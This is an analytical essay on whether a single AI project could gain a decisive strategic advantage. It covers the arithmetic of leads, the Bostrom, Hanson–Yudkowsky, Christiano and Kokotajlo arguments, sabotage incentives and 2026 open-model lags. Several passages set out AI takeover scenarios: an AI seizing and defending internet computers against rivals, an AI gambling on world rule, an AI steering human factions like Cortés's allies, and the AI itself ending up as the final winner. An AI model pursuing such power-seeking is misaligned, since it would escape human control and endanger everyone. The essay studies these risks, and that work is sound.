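A self-improvement loop could shorten the doubling times. In the fastest version of Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Suppose a rival follows the same path one week behind. At first the leader's level is only about 7 per cent higher than the rival's. It is 1.7 times the rival's when the leader has one month left, and 18 times when it has three days left.

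By then, however, the leader's software would be about 40,000 times better than at the start. If software has less room for improvement than that, the leader reaches the limit before the gap becomes large, and the rival reaches it a week later. The leader would have a big advantage for only a few days and would lose it unless it used those days to stop the rival.

### What could widen or close the gap

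Projects differ in hardware as well as software. Suppose software doubles in quality every month and the leader is three months ahead, but its main rival has ten times as many chips. The leader's software is 8 times better but runs on a tenth of the hardware, so the leader has only 0.8 times the rival's capability. If software doubled in quality every week, the same three-month lead would give the leader about 800 times the rival's capability.

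Growth rates can differ too. If two projects start level and one doubles every five months while the other doubles every six, the faster one is ahead by a factor of 4 after five years and 16 after ten. This route to dominance needs no head start, but for years the faster project has to keep others from gaining whatever makes it faster.

Power also depends on things that better software doesn't increase, such as the factories, fuel and land that armies and businesses need. If power rises only with the square root of software quality, making software 8 times better multiplies power by about 2.8, and making it 8,000 times better multiplies power by about 90.

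Rivals may join forces. A leader 1.2 times as strong as each of four rivals is weaker than any two of them together. If it is 8 times as strong as each, it is twice as strong as all four combined. No realistic alliance could match a leader 8,000 times as strong as each of its rivals.

Copying is harder to allow for, because it affects how a lead changes when growth speeds up. Suppose capability has been doubling every year and the leader is three months ahead. AI then speeds up research until capability doubles every month. If the rival has to wait until its own AI is good enough, it speeds up three months after the leader. The lead is still three months, but the leader goes from 1.2 to 8 times as capable as the rival. If the rival can instead rent the leader's AI or copy its methods immediately, both speed up together. The lead then shrinks to about a week, and the leader is still only 1.2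 times as capable.

Measuring a lead in months can therefore be misleading. The lead's importance depends on how many doublings it contains, and that depends on whether the leader shares the tools that make research faster.

### Which advantages a rival can share

The listed advantages differ in how easily rivals can obtain them and in how much more they help a large project than a small one.

| Advantage | Can rivals have it too? | Does it grow with the holder's size? | Can the holder deny it to others? |
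|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes, on similar chips | Hardly, because of Amdahl's law | Partly, by buying up the fastest chips |
| Larger hardware | Yes, if they can pay | Yes | Partly, since a chip in use is unavailable to others |
| Better algorithms and new mental modules | Yes, once they discover or copy them | Yes, since better software improves every computer that runs it | For a while, by secrecy |
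| Self-improvement | Yes | Yes, if returns stay high | Only by keeping the results secret |
| Freedom from human biases | Yes | No | No |
| Copying | Yes | Yes, until the chips run out | It can guard its own model's weights, but can't stop others from copying theirs |
| Sharing skills and memories | Yes, each among its own copies | Yes, since each copy can learn from more of the others | Largely, since minds of a different design can't read them |
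| Coordination among copies | Yes | Up to a point, since large teams are harder to organize | No, though it may disrupt its rivals' cooperation |

Rivals can have every one of these advantages. The strongest case for a single winner combines several of them. A project with more chips can run more copies of its system, and those copies may find better algorithms that let the project get more from its chips. But a rival with nearly as many chips can do nearly the same.

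In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called this issue "rivalness" or "exclusivity". Many people can use a good design at once unless a patent prevents it, but an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Sotala's botnet might therefore matter more for the computers it denies to rivals than for the 12,000 copies it could run.

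### Bostrom's two chapters

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses the advantages of digital minds and the prospect of a single winner in different chapters. Chapter 3 has a list of ten advantages much like the earlier lists, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it. Five come from hardware: the speed of the parts, the speed of signals between them, the number of parts, storage capacity, and reliability along with other benefits such as a longer life. The other five come from software: editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms.

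In each case, Bostrom compares machines with biological brains, as the earlier lists did. Human working memory, for example, holds only four or five items. An electronic mind could be the size of a dwarf planet and still send a signal across itself and back in a hundredth of a second. We can't infer from these comparisons how two machines would differ.

Of the listed advantages, memory sharing comes closest to letting one system overpower all others. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program pooling their databases every hour, so that each copy has what all the others have learned. But he notes that minds can exchange memories directly only if they store them in the same format. A large group of copies could therefore share memories that a rival of a different design couldn't use, although the rival's own copies could also share memories with each other.

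In chapter 5, which KatjaGrace summarized for the reading group, Bostrom asks whether one project will win. His answer depends on how far the leading project is ahead of the next. In his historical examples, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. A fast takeoff would make such a lead more valuable. A second project might begin its own takeoff before the first had finished and still end up far behind. The size of the lead also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments seize the winnings and how easily the leader can stay ahead.

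The advantages in chapter 3 can contribute to this argument. Copying and editing might make the takeoff faster, and Bostrom mentions that AI could solve the problem of disloyal staff, which would make leaks less likely. But another project's takeoff would be faster for the same reasons. The advantages therefore help explain why a lead might be so valuable, but they don't explain why any project would have a lead in the first place.

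Readers in the group questioned how long a lead would last. Bostrom had suggested that even a project watching the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One reader asked why a government with access to the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another answered that the follower might not realize for some time that its own approach was worse, and that the code might suit only the leader's hardware. Grace argued that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving quickly.

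In Chapter 5, Bostrom also considered whether the winner would use its advantage, and thought a superintelligence more likely to do so than a group of humans. As one reader explained, the United States would hardly have accepted a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in exchange for a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world. An AI that cared only about the average outcome, and valued ruling the world highly enough, might accept that gamble.

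### Hanson and Yudkowsky on local takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether a lead could become valuable enough for one project to win. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which discovers a set of tools it can use to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

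The closest real example Hanson knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start on such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

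Yudkowsky thought that using Engelbart's tools had improved them too slowly. He wanted to know how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its next round of work. A mouse makes an engineer slightly more productive, but the engineer's brain stays the same. If an AI designs a better AI, the better one can do the next round of design.

Hanson listed factors that affect the gap between competitors, and Yudkowsky accepted them all. For example, the best competitor will be further ahead of the rest if past wins help it win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap will be smaller if competitors buy from one another, follow shared standards or learn one another's secrets. Hanson believed that secrets had become harder to keep over history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, while farming and industry later spread among many peoples.

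Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked why the most advanced country hasn't kept extending its lead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could easily adopt what other countries had already learned. But early humans' genetic improvements never spread to chimpanzees, so humans pulled further ahead.

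AI projects might exchange improvements, as countries do, or develop separately, as species do. In Yudkowsky's "extremely local" scenario, a few projects keep their research secret, and their designs are too different for them to exchange improvements. One project then finds a basic algorithm that the others lack. Its seven-day lead grows into a technological advantage so large that it can shut down or restrict any competitor. In the "extremely global" scenario, many similar AIs trade improvements, and a project earns more by selling a discovery than by hiding it, so no project can take off without the others.

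Yudkowsky thought the local scenario more likely, mainly because he expected self-improvement to bring enormous returns. He illustrated this with a case that even he found too extreme to believe. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. The discoverer wouldn't sell the trick for a billion dollars, because it could soon have almost everything. The example is logically sound, but the conclusion comes entirely from the size of the returns. If the trick took five years to work, rivals would have time to find or steal it.

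Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which made him take Hanson's scenario more seriously. In both scenarios, he expected people to fall behind unless some AIs specifically wanted to help them, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

Hanson hadn't changed his mind by 2016, when he published *The Age of Em*, his book about emulations. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the local scenario. A small team with tiny resources would have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world, including all other AIs, within days to months. Hanson compared this to a comic book plot about a supervillain with a secret laboratory.

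Hanson gave 15 reasons for doubt. He argued, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to depend on progress in hardware, and that most research does not come from a few geniuses. A commenter objected that the works Hanson cited supported his claims much less strongly than his wording implied, and Muehlhauser agreed.

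Language models have since provided some support for each side. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a new design that greatly improved performance and that most language models now use. This counts against Hanson's claim that designs matter little. But OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's published design, which is closer to how Hanson expected innovations to spread. The leading projects have also needed substantial resources.

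### Christiano's 10,000-fold gain

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a small project with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of what the world produced in 2014.

Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. Small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is more useful when more people use it. In wartime they have more reason to keep it from enemies, but they still share it with allies, so he expected at most a handful of competing factions to remain. Anyone who predicts that AI will produce a single winner therefore has to explain why AI differs from other technologies.

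A reader called diegocaleiro replied that the requirement was too strict, because a project might need to overpower only the armies of the northern hemisphere, not half the world economy. He added that it might also steal wealth faster than the world could create it. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to rob everyone else.

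His opponent answered the point about armies with a good example, the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses as well as stealing, controls some of the police and breaks up cooperation among the rest. An AI could weaken a coalition in the same way without being stronger than all its members together. In a later comment on the same post, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them.

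Christiano did accept one way for a small company to win. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then have 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, partly because it would happen only if investors and governments failed to foresee it.

AI projects are now much larger than the one Christiano described, so they would need smaller gains. A company that spends $100 billion a year would have to become only 100 times more productive to reach the same $10 trillion. That is about seven doublings, compared with 13 for the billion-dollar team. But rivals and their governments would watch a company of that size much more closely.

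### Thirty years ahead of everyone else

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win even without a sudden jump. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. In his main example, ships, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a single ship of a new type could defeat an entire fleet of the old one. If AI makes everything 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage under these conditions at 30 per cent or more.

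His argument shows a weakness in measuring power by quantity. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year is only 1.8 times larger after 30 years, which is not enough to defeat the world. The new ships would win because they were different rather than more numerous. A modest lead may be decisive if it includes the right weapon, and we can't use the doubling formula to predict when that will happen.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how a project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world, taken together, innovates faster. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 200 innovations a year, the leader keeps 10 a year secret and its nearest rival keeps 9. After three years the leader has 630 and the rival 627. As Kokotajlo says, the leader stays in front without ever innovating faster than the world, but it has only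 half a per cent more innovations than its rival, and this percentage never changes. In this model, the leader gains a large advantage only if the secret innovations matter far more than the public ones or speed up its research. Kokotajlo expected them to speed it up, since a project with more innovations should also innovate more quickly.

The leading project would also have to keep its advances secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they wouldn't become 100 times faster along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but its first bomb still came four years after the American one. But Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, despite laws against exporting it. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy, though he wasn't very confident of this.

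In the scenario he finds plausible, the leader is a year ahead at first and six months ahead later. He equates the six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for a six-month lead to match 30 years.

### Rivals who would not wait

Rivals could also attack the leader before it was strong enough to defeat them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* summarizes, argues that countries would have a strong incentive to do this if they believed the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage. They could use hackers or bombs, and AI development is currently quite vulnerable to both.

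Whether rivals attack the leading project depends partly on how dangerous they believe it is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project will end in its own country's defeat. Sabotage would cut this to 5 per cent but carries a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous war. The total risk falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, so the government has reason to attack. If it had put the risk of defeat at only 8 per cent, and sabotage cut that to 2 per cent, attacking would raise the total risk to about 12 per cent. Governments that take the idea of a single winner seriously are therefore more likely to prevent one, or to start a war over it.

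Nuclear weapons make an advantage harder to turn into domination. If the leader attacks a country with 1,000 nuclear warheads and destroys or intercepts 99 per cent of them, ten still reach their targets. To remove this threat, the leader would have to disable nearly all the weapons, kill everyone who could order their use, or protect its own population from them. Deterrence might also fail if the leader didn't mind its losses, as in Shulman's scenario of a superorganism that replaces its dead with copies.

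Leopold Aschenbrenner expects technology to overcome this obstacle. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would give its owner an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagines robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Such weapons might work, but factories on that scale take time to build and are hard to hide. Other countries would probably see them in satellite images and have to decide whether to act before the interceptors were ready.

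The country with the advantage may also choose not to use it. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some of its senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore calls an advantage decisive only if its holder might plausibly be willing to use it. For example, a weapon that killed nearly everyone could be decisive for terrorists but useless to a democracy.

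A victorious country might not stay in control of its AI either. Amadori and colleagues note that an engineer who hid a back door in the system could seize power from the government that owned it. The final winner could then be a very small group, or the AI itself, even though the country had supplied the chips and the army.

### Leads in 2026

The size of current leads is easier to measure than their value. Several groups measure how far models with published weights trail the best models whose weights companies keep private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached an open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

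The lag depends partly on when someone measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

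Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that fit the doubling formula. Open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete, and this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lead of 4.4 months should therefore let closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which is the ratio Mozilla reports:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends probably won't both continue, because open models may be improving quickly by copying what closed models have already done, and they will have less to copy as they get closer.

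The leading company's closest rivals are usually other companies with closed models, and its lead over them can be even smaller. In late October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. In this puzzle, a solver must choose true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. The conjecture held that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's algorithm is still slow, but its running time grows more slowly than the conjecture allowed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Anthropic then released its own refutation. The two companies' models reached the result independently, according to the Russian science journalist Самойлова (2026) in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*.

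A month later, the two companies nearly tied again when both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Computational Complexity, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026). Two near-ties on such hard problems are good evidence that neither company was far ahead in mathematics that autumn.

They are weaker evidence about the exact size of the lead, because companies choose when to publish. Anthropic released its refutation after OpenAI's, but the order of release doesn't show which company's model found a refutation first. A company that wanted to hide its lead could have waited for months or published nothing.

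Small gaps today also don't show what would happen if growth became much faster. At the current doubling time of 5.5 months, Raschka's 93-day gap amounts to a factor of about 1.5 in capability. If capability doubled every month, the same gap would be a factor of 8, and if it doubled every week, a factor of 10,000. Christiano's small team needed a gain of that size too, although task length and company productivity are very different measures. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that growth has sped up, but by far less than that. If the doubling time halved, the 93-day gap would be a factor of about 2.

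Followers would also need to keep the access they have now to the leaders' products and much of the research. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models and used them only for their own research, rivals would no longer speed up along with them. A three-month lag would then be much harder to close than it is today.

The public figures might not reveal this change. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose two companies release equally good products, but one has an unreleased model three months ahead of its product and the other has one only a month ahead. The first company's hidden two-month lead is a factor of 1.3 at the current doubling time, or a factor of 4 if capability doubles every month, but the public would see a tie in both cases. Someone would need access to both companies' unreleased models to find the difference,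 as METR had to some of Anthropic's data in 2026.
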